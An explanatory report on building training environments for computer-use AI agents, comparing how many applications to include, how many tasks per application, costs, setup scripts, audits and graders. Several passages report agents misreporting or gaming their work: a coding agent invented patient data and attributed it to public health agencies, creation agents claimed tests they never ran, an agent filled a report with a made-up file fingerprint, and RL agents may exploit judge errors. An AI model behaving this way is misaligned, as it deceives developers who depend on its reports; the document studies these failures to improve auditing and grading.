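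Each of the 44 occupations has at least 30 tasks in the full test and five in the public part. General and operations managers earn about 265 times as much in total as concierges, but an average over the tasks counts the two occupations equally. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, therefore weights the public tasks by each sector's GDP and by employment within the sector. Developers of computer-use tests can likewise choose programs for variety and weight the scores by economic importance, so including a niche program need not distort the overall result.

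GDPval's rule is for choosing occupations, not software, and GDPval excludes tasks that need proprietary software tools. A developer who borrows the rule would still have to decide which programs each occupation needs.

### The case for niche tools

Niche tools have interfaces that agents rarely encounter elsewhere. Aggarwal and colleagues include Subsurface, a log for scuba dives; Vital Recorder, which displays a patient's vital signs during surgery; and OpenBCI GUI, which displays brain signals. In one task, the agent plays a clinician who must set up a display that compares activity in the two halves of the brain. The agent has to read several moving traces at once, which no office program requires.

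Aggarwal and colleagues sorted 208 programs by how visually demanding they are. They put 34 in the most demanding class, which includes programs that display three-dimensional views, map layers or waveforms. They also judged that half of the 208 require knowledge of a particular field.

Professional programs are also hard because, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out, an action can look right on the screen and still break a later step of the work. For example, an agent might enter a cow's antibiotic treatment in a farm record system but leave out the period during which the farm can't sell her milk. The entry would look complete, and the next day's milk could go on sale. The paper concludes that getting better at finding the right button doesn't by itself make an agent reliable at professional work.

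In one analysis, an agent using the medical imaging program 3D Slicer could place a measurement on the visible slice within six steps. But when a task required finding the widest point of the aorta, the agent lacked the anatomical knowledge to be sure which slice was right, and it kept searching instead of choosing one. Practice in the program could teach the agent when to stop searching, but it is less clearly a good way to teach anatomy, which a model can also learn from textbooks.

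*OSWorld 2.0* gives most of its specialised tools only one to three tasks each, while general programs such as LibreOffice Writer recur across many. The paper says the specialised tools still account for much of the unique expertise that the test requires. It does not measure this, but the claim suggests that a test needs only a few tasks per niche tool to show that an agent lacks an ability. Training the ability would probably take many more tasks.

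### The case against niche tools

Few people use niche applications, which is an argument against giving them slots. Making an agent slightly more reliable in a spreadsheet helps far more workers than teaching it to master dive-logging software.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a test of long tasks on desktop computers and phones, focuses on everyday applications. They were chosen to represent ordinary use, and so that they could be started in a known state and scored from the final result. This is sensible for a test of a general assistant, but its definition of everyday software is broad and includes 3D editors and tools for inspecting network traffic.

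Realistic data can be scarce too. Aggarwal and colleagues told their coding agents to use only real data, which is easiest to find in fields that publish it. Astronomers share telescope images and hospitals release anonymised scans, but few farms or repair shops publish their records. In the environment for OpenELIS, a system for managing medical laboratories, the coding agent made up the patient data and credited it to public health agencies in its comments. An audit by the same model accepted the data, and only a different model detected the fabrication.

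Specialised work is also harder to score, because few developers can tell whether an answer is right. In one astronomy task, the agent measures how much a star dims when a planet passes in front of it, then calculates the planet's size. The verifier's notes list a dip of about 1.4% and a radius of about 1.79 times Jupiter's, but the formula in the same notes gives about 1.84 for that dip. A tolerant verifier would accept either figure, since they differ by only 3%. A strict one could mark correct work as wrong, and someone who didn't know the formula would have no reason to suspect a problem.

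These objections apply to some niche tools much more than to others, so a developer with only a few niche slots should consider more than each candidate's weight. The best candidates require an ability that no other program in the set exercises, and come from fields with public data and known answers. The geology program in the worked example may therefore deserve a slot before the farm record system, even though it has half the weight. Geological surveys publish maps and measurements that a developer can load into it, and its maps and rock layers have little in common with a hospital system's forms.

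## Choosing between more applications and more tasks per application

Money and time spent adding an application to a training set could instead go into more tasks for the others, so a developer has to decide how many applications to build and how much practice to provide in each. Three projects published experiments on this question in 2026. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because "depth" can mean either more tasks in the same program or longer tasks whose steps depend on each other.

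### Doubling the data in Gym-Anything

Aggarwal and colleagues trained their two-billion-parameter model on varying amounts of data and tested each version on separate tasks from all 200 programs. In one series of runs, they trained on all the tasks from 50, 100 or 200 programs. In the other, they trained on 25%, 50% or 100% of the tasks from all 200. In both series, the average score (out of 100) rose by about 3.5 points each time the data doubled.

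The first series alone can't show that variety helps, because doubling the number of programs also doubled the number of tasks. Comparing runs with equal amounts of data is more informative.

| Share of the data | Fewer programs | Fewer tasks per program |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 programs, all tasks | 200 programs, a quarter of the tasks |
| 50% | 100 programs, all tasks | 200 programs, half of the tasks |
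| 100% | 200 programs, all tasks | The same run |

The run with all the data scored 22.5, up from 12.7 before training. Subtracting 3.5 points for each halving gives about 19 for both runs with half of the data and about 15.5 for both runs with a quarter. So with the same amount of data, spreading the tasks over more programs made little difference to the average. These estimates are rough because 3.5 is approximate for both series. If each doubling of the data actually added 3 points in one series and 4 in the other, the two runs with a quarter of the data would be two points apart.

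The result is still surprising, because the model trained on 50 programs had never practised in three-quarters of the software in the test, while the model trained on a quarter of the tasks had practised in all of it. One possible reason is that the second model had too little practice in each program to learn where the controls are. The full training set contained only about 2,000 successful attempts, or ten per program, so a quarter of it would be two or three per program.

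### Programs left out of training

An average over all 200 programs also hides who benefits. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore trained models on a quarter and on half of the programs and scored the trained and held-out software separately. With a quarter of the programs, the scores were:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained software | 16.7 | 24.2 | 7.5 |
| Held-out software | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

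The programs used in training were easier for the model from the start, so the two gains are not perfectly comparable. It is better to compare each gain with the gain on the same programs when the model trains on all 200. Across both subset sizes, training on the subset produced 65–87% of that full gain on the programs in the subset, but only 22–27% on held-out programs.

Skill carries over to unfamiliar programs, but most of the benefit stays in the software the model practised in. In the programs it trained on, the model fell 13–35% short of the full gain, although it had seen all of their training tasks. The rest of the gain came from practice in other programs, so adding an application can help an agent a little in the applications it already knows.

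If a quarter of the programs score 24.2 and the rest score 14.1, the average is about 16.6, close to the 15.5 estimated above for equal data. A developer with a fixed amount of data can therefore improve the agent a lot on a few programs or a little on many, with a similar average score.

Skill probably also carries over better between similar programs, since much more of it carried over in SoftwareGym, where the training set included every kind of program in the test.

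### CUA-Gym's three training sets

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of variety and volume directly. They trained three copies of a 35-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts in their web replicas. They used distillation because repeating reinforcement learning for every set would have cost too much. The table shows the number of successful attempts per environment in each set.

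| | 3,000 attempts in total | 6,000 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| **10 environments** | 300 each | No such run |
| **80 environments** | 38 each | 75 each |

Spreading the same 3,000 attempts across 80 environments instead of 10 modestly improved the OSWorld-Verified score. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 in the 80 environments improved it substantially more.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger volume of attempts can't replace variety. To test this, they would have needed a fourth run, with 6,000 attempts in the original 10 environments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three models scored 50, 51 and 54. If the fourth scored 53, doubling the attempts in the narrow set would have raised the score more than adding 70 environments did. If it scored 50, extra attempts would have helped only when combined with variety. The published runs are compatible with both outcomes.

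The paper also points out that the model trained on 80 environments and 6,000 attempts beat the one trained on 10 environments, despite having a quarter as many attempts per environment. But it had twice as many attempts in total, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

The modest gain could also be due to chance. On a test of about 370 tasks with a pass rate near 55%, the standard error of a single score is about 2.6 points. The choice of the 10 environments matters too, since ten chat and mail programs would be a narrower set than ten programs from different occupations. Repeating the experiment with several sets of 10 would show how much the choice affects the result.

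OSWorld-Verified may understate the value of variety, because it consists mainly of desktop software and the model practised in web replicas. Seventy more web applications might have helped more on unfamiliar websites.

The evidence for using more tasks is stronger. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score and was still improving when it ended.

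### What Echoverse means by depth

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should improve the environments they have before adding more. Their team at Microsoft Research built twelve environments. Ten each imitate a class of application, such as online banking, team chat, code hosting or hospital billing, and the other two each train agents on a single type of interface control.

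They call an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require and each workflow changes the stored data precisely enough for a verifier to check. For example, a banking replica without a mortgage calculator is still deep if no task needs one, but a booking site where the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow, no matter how many pages it has.

This definition makes depth easier to achieve, since a developer doesn't have to copy a whole product. The developer does have to decide on the workflows before building, because an environment deep enough for one set of tasks can be too shallow for another.

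Pandya and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 21,009 of GPT-5.4's successful attempts at tasks in the twelve environments. The model's average over fourteen sets of test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Most of these test tasks come from the environments the model trained in, so the average mainly measures improvement in familiar software.

### Shallow and deep practice for the same sites

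To test the effect of depth, Pandya and colleagues built a shallow and a deep environment for two websites, the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI model library Hugging Face. The shallow environment had short, self-contained tasks, while in the deep one, early actions changed the options available later. The researchers then tested the trained models on the live sites.

| Live site | Before training | After shallow practice | After deep practice |
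|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The deep practice also made the agent less likely to get stuck. On Hugging Face, it ran out of steps on 9 of 37 tasks, down from 15.

The drop on Allrecipes is weak evidence that shallow practice does harm, because with a few dozen tasks per site, five percentage points is one or two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face is more convincing because it amounts to about six tasks. The two training sets were similar in size but not matched attempt for attempt, and Pandya and colleagues say the experiment can't measure how much depth is worth.

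The experiment also compares kinds of task rather than numbers of tasks. Its results support replacing ten one-step tasks with ten long ones, but they are not evidence for writing a hundred tasks for a program instead of fifty.

Long tasks suit some programs better than others. In their $25-per-program trial, Aggarwal and colleagues also trained on only the first 50 steps of each attempt instead of up to 200. The average scores were close, at 22.7 and 23.8. In the medical record system OpenEMR, training on the shorter attempts gave a score of only 8.5, less than half the score from the longer ones. In GIMP, the shorter attempts gave a better score, at 64.2 against 60.1. Updating a patient's record means working through many screens that depend on one another, while many picture edits take only a few actions.

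Repairing an environment can also increase the useful practice it provides. In EchoStay, the lodging site in *Echoverse*, a faulty control for the number of guests made many bookings impossible. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. After two rounds of such improvements, a model trained on EchoStay scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for one trained on the earlier version. That is a large gain without adding a new application, but each model was tested on its own version of the site, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tasks.

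### When more attempts stop helping

Pandya and colleagues favour more tasks per application, but their scaling experiment also supports using more applications. They kept the twelve environments and their proportions fixed and increased the number of successful attempts from 6,400 to 20,000. The average score in those environments kept rising, though more slowly. The extra attempts barely helped on live websites, where the score rose from 54.8% to 55.6% on WebVoyager and fell from 40.1% to 37.2% on Online-Mind2Web.

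Pandya and colleagues also varied the number of environments, from two to twelve according to the accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *Echoverse*. The WebVoyager score was highest with the full set. The average score in the environments rose too, but this is weak evidence that variety helps, because each added environment was also part of the test. They don't say whether they kept the total number of attempts constant as they added environments, so additional attempts may explain part of this gain as well.

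The three projects' results are easier to reconcile once the amount of practice per application is taken into account.

| Project | Size of trained model | Applications | Successful attempts per application | Effect of more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything | 2 billion | 50–200 | About 3–10 | Steady gains |
| CUA-Gym | 35 billion | 10–80 | 38–300 | Large gain from 38 to 75 |
| Echoverse | 9 billion | 2–12 | About 530–1,670 in the test of volume | Almost no gain on live websites |

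With a few dozen attempts per application or fewer, more practice in the same software still helped considerably. Beyond about 500 attempts, it no longer improved the agent's performance on unfamiliar sites. The models and tests differ too much to locate a precise turning point, but adding applications plausibly becomes the better choice somewhere between 75 and 500 successful attempts per application.

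New environments seem to help most when they resemble the software the agent will use. When Pandya and colleagues added their code-hosting environment to an earlier, smaller training set, the score on the live GitHub site rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. The WebVoyager average, which covers many other kinds of site, rose by only two points.

### Many versions of one control

Some failures come from one type of control that appears in many applications. An agent may find the right hotel but fail to enter the dates because it can't operate an unfamiliar calendar. Adding another booking site would give it practice with one more calendar.

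Pandya and colleagues instead built an environment with 100 small web pages that present six types of date picker in different settings and styles. They kept ten other types for testing, including scroll wheels and a picker for fiscal quarters. They built a second environment in the same way for search filters.

Training on the date pickers alone raised the score on the held-out types from 34.0% to 54.0%. It also raised the score on held-out filters from 62.8% to 82.1%, although the model had not practised with filters. On Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, training on both environments raised the score from 29.5% to 34.3%, and training on all twelve raised it to 37.2% under the same conditions. The two single-control environments therefore produced more than half of the gain, although they account for only 17% of the attempts in the full training set.

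This adds variety to the interface with little effort, and it reduces the need for general office applications as practice with menus and forms. It can't replace a specialist program, because an agent can learn to use any calendar without learning how a hospital schedules surgery.

### The preference for faithful simulations

Amazon's AGI Lab, which trains agents in simulated websites, reached a view similar to Microsoft's. Making Mind's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* (2026), a podcast episode with an engineer who leads this work, makes the case for simulations that reproduce every quirk of an interface rather than thousands of basic ones.

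The lab's written account, Amazon Science's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL*, explains why. If only the buttons on the expected route work in a simulation, an agent learns only that route and fails as soon as a real site behaves differently. The article also says that task design matters more than the number of tasks. For instance, an agent learns little from "Buy a shirt", but has to search, filter and compare prices when asked for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in a certain size.

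Amazon Science's preference for a few faithful simulations over many simple ones is advice from practitioners, as it reports no experiment comparing the two. It also recommends many different layouts and records within the simulations, because agents overfit easily.

### Larger models

The earliest public account of a large computer-use model shows that a capable model can learn the basics of clicking and typing from a handful of programs. When Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said it had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and had been surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. But the model completed only 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld when it worked from screenshots, so the account doesn't show that a few programs are enough to prepare a model for professional work.

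Later work offers little evidence on large models. Wang and colleagues also trained a 397-billion-parameter model, but they varied the number of environments only for the 35-billion-parameter model. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that larger models may generalise better across software and leave the question to future work. If they are right, the 22–27% figure for held-out software understates how well the models that most companies want to train would generalise.

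GPT-5.4's scores in *Echoverse* are indirect evidence of what large models need from training. Without training on the held-out date pickers, it completed 94.7% of the tasks that used them, compared with 52.0% for the nine-billion-parameter model trained on all twelve environments. In EchoStay, where a successful attempt takes about 34 actions on average, GPT-5.4 completed only 50.4%. It had much more trouble with long bookings than with unfamiliar controls. Newer models have probably improved on both, but large models may still gain more from long, connected tasks than from another application's menus.

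Training on many applications matters much less for an agent that will work in only one. NVIDIA (2026) trained its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model on a single customer-support program and raised its score from 50% to 85% on 20 held-out tasks. Before training, the model would find the right customer and fill in the form but save the request with normal priority instead of urgent. All the test tasks come from the same program, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at anything else.

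### Spending a million dollars

Prices put these choices into concrete terms. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, including its grader. Suppose a developer has $1 million, each replica costs $20,000 (the reported price for a website), and each task costs $1,000. With a budget *B*, *n* applications, a price of *c*<sub>app</sub> per application and a price of *c*<sub>task</sub> per task, the number of tasks per application is

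*m* = (*B* / *n* − *c*<sub>app</sub>) / *c*<sub>task</sub>

Ten applications would have ($100,000 − $20,000) / $1,000 = 80 tasks each, while 40 applications would have ($25,000 − $20,000) / $1,000 = 5 tasks each. The table shows the number of tasks per application across the reported range of prices.

| Applications | $200 per task | $1,000 per task | $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 80 | 40 |
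| 20 | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 | 25 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

At $1,000 per task, a developer with ten applications can afford 800 tasks in total, while one with 40 applications can afford only 200. The experiments above compared breadth and volume at equal amounts of data, but here quadrupling the number of applications means giving up three-quarters of the tasks.

The evidence suggests that accepting fewer tasks in order to add applications is a bad trade. In CUA-Gym, increasing the number of environments eightfold helped less than doubling the data. In Gym-Anything, each halving of the data lowered performance by about 3.5 points, so cutting the tasks from 800 to 200 would lower it by about seven, and nothing in that experiment suggests that variety would make up for the loss.

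Twenty applications with 30 tasks each are a better compromise. Going from 10 to 20 applications reduces the total from 800 tasks to 600, which would lower the score by about 1.5 points on the same scale. Going from 20 to 40 reduces the total to 200, which would lower the score by about 5.5 points. These figures come from a small model and can't be used to predict another model's scores, but the prices still mean that the first extra applications displace few tasks and the last ones use up almost the whole task budget.

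A developer might object that the agent has to work in all 40 programs. Suppose practice with 80 tasks produces a certain gain in a program, and each program left out gets a quarter of that gain, as in the held-out test. Training on ten of the 40 would then produce an average of

(10 × 1 + 30 × 0.25) / 40 = 0.44

of the gain. Building all 40 would be better only if five tasks per program produced more than 44% of the gain from 80. This seems unlikely for a small model. In Gym-Anything, a quarter of the tasks in every program produced only about 29% of the full gain, and five is a sixteenth of 80. But the average hides a large inequality between the ten programs and the other 30, which matters if different customers depend on each of them.

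Five tasks per application are also too few for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Before training, Pandya and colleagues let the model try each candidate task four times and kept only those it solved one, two or three times. This left 35 tasks in the banking environment and 41 in the music service, so they repeated some to reach the 60 they wanted from each. Training on five environments with 353 different tasks then raised the score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. If a similar filter removed half of the tasks in the 40-application plan, each application would have two or three left, with none to spare for testing.

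Computing costs make the total number of tasks matter even more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, computing would add $1.9 million to the cost of the 800-task plan and $480,000 to the cost of the 200-task plan. If the developer's $1 million also had to cover computing, each task would cost $3,400, and the developer could afford about 23 tasks in each of ten applications, or one in each of 40.

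Cheaper tasks strengthen the case for more applications. At $200 per task, the 40-application plan has 25 tasks per application and the ten-application plan has 400, and the agent may learn little from the last of those. Cheaper applications have the same effect. At SoftwareGym's cost of about $71 per synthesised application, the number of applications hardly affects the task budget. If a faithful replica of a complex product costs $300,000, however, the developer could buy only three and have $100,000 left for tasks.

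The developer can spend the budget in stages. Ten applications with 20 tasks each would cost $400,000. The developer could train the agent on eight of them, first with half of the tasks and then with all of them, and test it on the other two each time. If doubling the tasks doesn't improve the agent's results on those two, the remaining $600,000 could buy 15 new applications with 20 tasks each. If it does, the same money could buy 60 more tasks for each of the original ten.

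## Building, resetting and grading the chosen applications

A program can pass the access screen and still be unusable for training. Developers may be unable to start it reliably from a script, find realistic data to put in it, or create a grader that can distinguish good work from bad. They discover these problems only when they build the environment, so construction is also the last stage of selection.

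OpenEMR, a medical record system that runs in a web browser, is a useful example because a developer can host it for free. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' OpenEMR tasks, the agent records an old vaccination for a patient named Jayson Fadel. It has to enter details including the date, injection site, manufacturer and lot number, D2894AA.

### Setup scripts

Earlier projects mostly prepared an application by hand and saved the whole virtual machine. Nobody can easily see what such a saved machine contains, and changing one setting means repeating the manual work. Gym-Anything instead builds each environment from three scripts and a configuration file, which specifies the operating system, processors, memory and network access. For the vaccination task, the work would divide roughly like this:

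| Script | General purpose | In OpenEMR |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Installs the program and whatever it depends on | Sets up the web server, the database and OpenEMR itself |
| Configure | Loads the data and settings that all tasks share | Creates staff accounts and loads patient records |
| Task setup | Prepares the starting state of one task | Makes sure this vaccination isn't already on file and opens the browser |

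Every OpenEMR task shares the first two scripts, so a new task needs only a new version of the third. After the attempt, an export script collects the results for the grader.

Programs that pass the same access screening can differ greatly in how hard these scripts are to write. A web system made of several services shows an error page if the browser opens before the database is ready. A coding agent in Gym-Anything ran into this and added a step that waits for each service to respond, and later environments of the same kind reused that step. On Windows, simulated mouse and keyboard signals don't reliably reach every application, so Gym-Anything sends them through a helper program that runs inside the desktop session.

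Finding suitable data is often the harder problem. A medical record system for training can't contain real, named patients, so someone has to find anonymised or simulated records with believable histories. If the database held only three patients, the agent would get no practice in telling apart people with similar names.

### Checkpoints and parallel copies

Gym-Anything saves a checkpoint after each of the three scripts, because running them all before every attempt would take far too long. A different OpenEMR task can start from the checkpoint saved after the configure script, and a repeated attempt at the same task can start from the checkpoint saved after task setup.

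Restoring a checkpoint of the disk alone requires the machine to boot again, which takes 2–5 minutes. A full snapshot also stores the memory and running processes, so it restores in about 3 seconds with the browser still open on the right page. If a training run makes 48,000 attempts, 400 at a time, each of the 400 machines resets 120 times. Each machine then spends six hours waiting if a reset takes three minutes, or six minutes if it takes three seconds.

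Aggarwal and colleagues ran their 400 or more parallel environments on 1,600 processors, about four each. The copies share one saved disk, and each stores only its own changes, so 400 copies of OpenEMR take up much less space than 400 installations. Full snapshots work only in QEMU, one of the systems Gym-Anything uses to run virtual machines. With Docker containers, a checkpoint saves the files but the processes have to restart. An application that has to run that way, or needs far more memory than the others, uses more computing resources in every training attempt.

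### The creation and audit agents

A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, writes the scripts, following about 800 lines of instructions. It researches the program, looks for public data, studies similar environments, launches the program and fixes what doesn't work. It also has to leave evidence, such as screenshots, logs and the results of database queries.

The agent often stops too early. It may fill the program with placeholder data, leave it at a setup wizard instead of the main screen, or claim to have tested something it never ran. Telling it to reread its instructions fixes many of these omissions. A second agent with the same tools then audits the environment. It is told to treat the first agent as an adversary, ignore all comments in the code and trust only what it can verify.

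The audit found some faults that would have ruined the task. In PEBL, a program for psychology experiments, the instruction told the agent to respond with the arrow keys, but the experiment accepted only the shift keys. SeisComP, which monitors earthquakes, came with no screenshots, so there was no evidence that it worked. The first agent corrected both after the audit.

Other faults made tasks too easy. One task for the network analysis program Wireshark was to count the queries in a file, but the instruction gave the correct answer, "19", as an example of the format. Another Wireshark task was to identify which computer had sent the most data, but the recording contained only two computers. The most common fault was an instruction that listed every click, which left the agent nothing to work out.

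Real data doesn't guarantee realistic tasks. The Wireshark recordings, for example, were genuine samples, but they were published for teaching. Before including a specialised program, a developer should check how large and varied the public data for it is.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether the auditor should be a different model from the creator. Across ten applications, a different model found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment. Most of these were low or moderate in severity, and same-model audits also caught every critical issue. In OpenELIS, the laboratory system with the invented patient data, both kinds of audit found that one task required the agent to validate laboratory results when the system contained none. Using a second model is therefore worthwhile, but it matters less than doing the audit.

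Neither kind of audit proves that a task is solvable. The developers confirmed that every program launches, but they did not solve every task from start to finish.

### Growing a set of tasks from five examples

For each program, an agent that can run the software writes five seed tasks. A cheaper language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes 75 more, using the seeds as examples but without running the software. A vision model compares each task's opening screen with its instruction and removes tasks where the two don't match. Eighty tasks for each of 200 programs would make 16,000. After all the filtering, 12,103 remained, about three-quarters of that number.

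In a test on ten programs, 88.9% of the tasks written with seeds started in the right state, compared with 55.2% of those written without them. This measures only the opening screen, but a closer look at three of the programs suggests that seeds also made the tasks better. With seeds, the Firefox tasks involved research on real websites, such as finding grants for a fundraiser. Without seeds, the tasks tended to demonstrate features of the browser, such as saving a website's security certificate, and took fewer steps.

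### Grading by checklist

Once Fadel's record is saved, a grader has to decide whether it is right. A script could read the entry from OpenEMR's database and compare it with the expected values, but this method needs code for each program. A vision model could instead check screenshots of the attempt. This works for anything visible on the screen, but the model might miss one wrong character in the lot number.

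Aggarwal and colleagues grade with a vision model and give it the right answers. A coding agent extracts these answers from the setup scripts and, where possible, checks them online. In one task, the agent under test has to add up the length of an operator's drone flights in October 2023. The grader receives information that the agent under test doesn't see, namely that two flights count, of 45 and 90 minutes, and that the total is 135 minutes.

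Another model turns the task into a checklist, and the score is

*V* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* × *v<sub>i</sub>*

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for item *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the vision model judges the item complete and 0 if not. A separate list covers cheating, and a violation sets the whole score to zero. In a forensics task, for example, the agent did the analysis correctly but filled its report with the same made-up file fingerprint again and again.

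The developers compared three graders with human judgement on 60 attempts. The checklist agreed with people on 93.3% of them. A vision model that gave a single verdict agreed on 81.7%, and scripts written by a language model agreed on only 43.3%. The scripts failed mainly because they couldn't parse the files the programs saved.

### CUA-Gym's case for scripts

Wang and colleagues argue instead that a model used as a judge introduces errors that destabilise reinforcement learning, so they grade every task in CUA-Gym with a script.

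They also split the work between two agents to make the scripts more reliable. The first, the generator, builds two copies of the environment, one in the starting state and one with the task already completed. The second, the discriminator, writes the grading script. It sees the instruction and both copies, but not the code that produced them. If it saw that code, it might check for those particular steps and reject a correct result reached another way.

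The two agents revise their work until, among other conditions, the script distinguishes the finished state from the starting one. Several model votes then screen the task for unclear wording and ways to cheat, and a strong agent attempts it to confirm that it is solvable and that the score reflects success. This leaves 32,112 tasks, though the last step probably removes some sound tasks that were merely too hard for that agent.

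The scripts check only the final state, so an agent that deleted Fadel's record and then recreated it exactly could get full marks.

### How both positions can be right

Gym-Anything and CUA-Gym tested different kinds of script. Gym-Anything's 43.3% figure is for scripts that a model wrote for the project's comparison, many of which couldn't read the saved data. CUA-Gym adds a task to its collection only after the task's script works on both an unfinished and a finished example, which would expose many errors of that kind.

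The projects also use the scores differently. Aggarwal and colleagues used their scores to test agents and to select successful attempts for distillation. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes in response to its scores, so it can learn to produce results that the judge wrongly accepts.

Even without such exploitation, a small error rate can make a large share of rewards wrong when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts every success and also 5% of failures. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the judge also passes about 48 of the 950 failures, so nearly half of the attempts it rewards are failures, even though it agrees with people about 95% of the time. If 500 attempts succeed, only 25 of the 525 it rewards are failures. A judge that is good enough for everyday software may therefore be unsuitable for a niche tool in which the agent almost always fails.

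A grading script that can't read a file typically gives every attempt a zero. Under the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, the agent then learns nothing from the task, which wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce wrong actions. If a judge wrongly accepts one of four failed attempts, that attempt gets an *A* of +1.7, and training makes its actions more likely.

The evidence that judges destabilise training is nevertheless limited. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment from an earlier project, ZeroGUI, and report that their own runs improved steadily, but they did not compare those runs with ones that used a judge. OpenWebRL, described earlier, used GPT-4.1 as the judge for reinforcement learning on live websites and still produced a strong agent. Developers can manage the risk from judges, especially on tasks the agent already completes fairly often.

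### OpenComputer's state inspectors

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) designs its environments to be gradable from the start. It covers 33 desktop applications and 1,000 tasks. For each application, a coding agent writes a state inspector, a program that reports facts such as the value of a cell or the list of bookmarks. Depending on the application, the inspector reads saved files or a database, or queries the running program. An inspector has about 18 commands on average, and a task combines about seven checks.

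The task writer first proposes realistic tasks without seeing what the inspector can check. If the inspector lacks a check that a task needs, the agent adds it. This order prevents the task writer from choosing tasks because they are easy to grade.

The inspectors were tested before use, but many checks still failed in practice. The developers had a strong agent attempt 450 fairly simple tasks and compared the checks with a language model's assessment. They found faulty checks in 76 tasks, about one in six, and the automatic repair fixed 68 of them within three rounds. On a separate set of 120 attempts that people had graded, agreement with the human grades rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

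| Project | Grader | Attempts compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-Anything | Checklist with known answers, read by a vision model | 60 | 93.3% |
| Gym-Anything | Single verdict by a vision model | 60 | 81.7% |
| Gym-Anything | Scripts written by a model | 60 | 43.3% |
| OpenComputer | State inspectors after repair | 120 | 94% (113 attempts) |
| OpenComputer | Language model with the same checklist | 120 | 79% (95 attempts) |

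These figures come from different programs and agents, so small differences between the projects mean little. But they suggest that repair matters more than the choice between code and a model. The weak result for OpenComputer's judge also suggests that a checklist alone isn't enough, and that much of the accuracy of Gym-Anything's grader may come from its access to the answers.

The judge's mistakes typically involved tiny visual differences. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right in a screenshot. Code, by contrast, can miss errors that are easy to see. In the diagram editor Draw.io, it can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to tell whether the arrow connects the right boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 such tasks out of the test because code couldn't fully check them.

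The loss is small, but it affects layout and geometry. A developer who chose applications only because code can grade them easily would have many databases and forms and few drawing programs. For the abilities that depend most on seeing the screen, grading with a vision model with known answers, or with both code and a vision model, is worth the extra errors.

GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks in OpenComputer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4%. EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, scored 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified but only 10.9% on OpenComputer. OpenComputer's wider range of software may explain part of that drop, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

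### CUA-Universe's two interfaces

Many programs also accept typed commands, and a script that can read a program's state can often change it too. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents environments in which agents can use both the screen and a command line. The environments cover 16 desktop applications, eight from OSWorld and eight others, including Blender, the map program QGIS and the audio editor Audacity.

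A coding agent installs each program and assembles a set of commands for it. Some programs come with commands, others have a scripting interface that the agent can wrap, and for the rest it writes new ones. This produced about 404 commands, from 10 for the mail program Thunderbird to 46 for the image editor GIMP. The commands and the graphical interface work on the same project, so a computer-use agent can find an object on the screen and then change it with a command.

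Shi and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 4,923 successful attempts by Kimi K2.5 and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| After training | 23.4% | 40.2% |

After training, the model solved 41 more tasks with access to commands than with the screen alone, which is the headline gain of 16.8 percentage points. Access to commands gained the other models only two to eight tasks, so most of the benefit depended on training. With the screen alone, the model solved only about four more tasks after training than before.

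Most of the gain came from training on the applications used in OSWorld. A version of the model trained only on the eight applications outside OSWorld reached 27.4% with commands, about three points above the untrained model.

The project used GPT-5.4 to judge which attempts to train on. Of 480 attempts that the judge accepted, people rated 475 as fully successful and five as partly successful. Overall, the judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time, after weighting for how often it accepts attempts. This is good evidence that a judge can be strict enough to select examples for distillation. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, where an agent could discover judging errors that are rare in such a sample.

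### Does a program still need a graphical interface?

Gym-Anything's access screen rejects programs without a graphical interface because they give an agent no practice in using a screen. The results with commands show that a graphical interface doesn't guarantee such practice, though they don't undermine the reason for rejecting programs that lack one.

Shi and colleagues wrote 160 test tasks that were meant to require both the graphical interface and the command line. In the recorded attempts, GPT-5.5 acted only through commands and got the best score, 0.768 out of 1. The model they trained used commands for about a quarter of its actions and scored 0.582. Agents can evidently complete many of these tasks without clicking anything, although they may still need to look at the screen.

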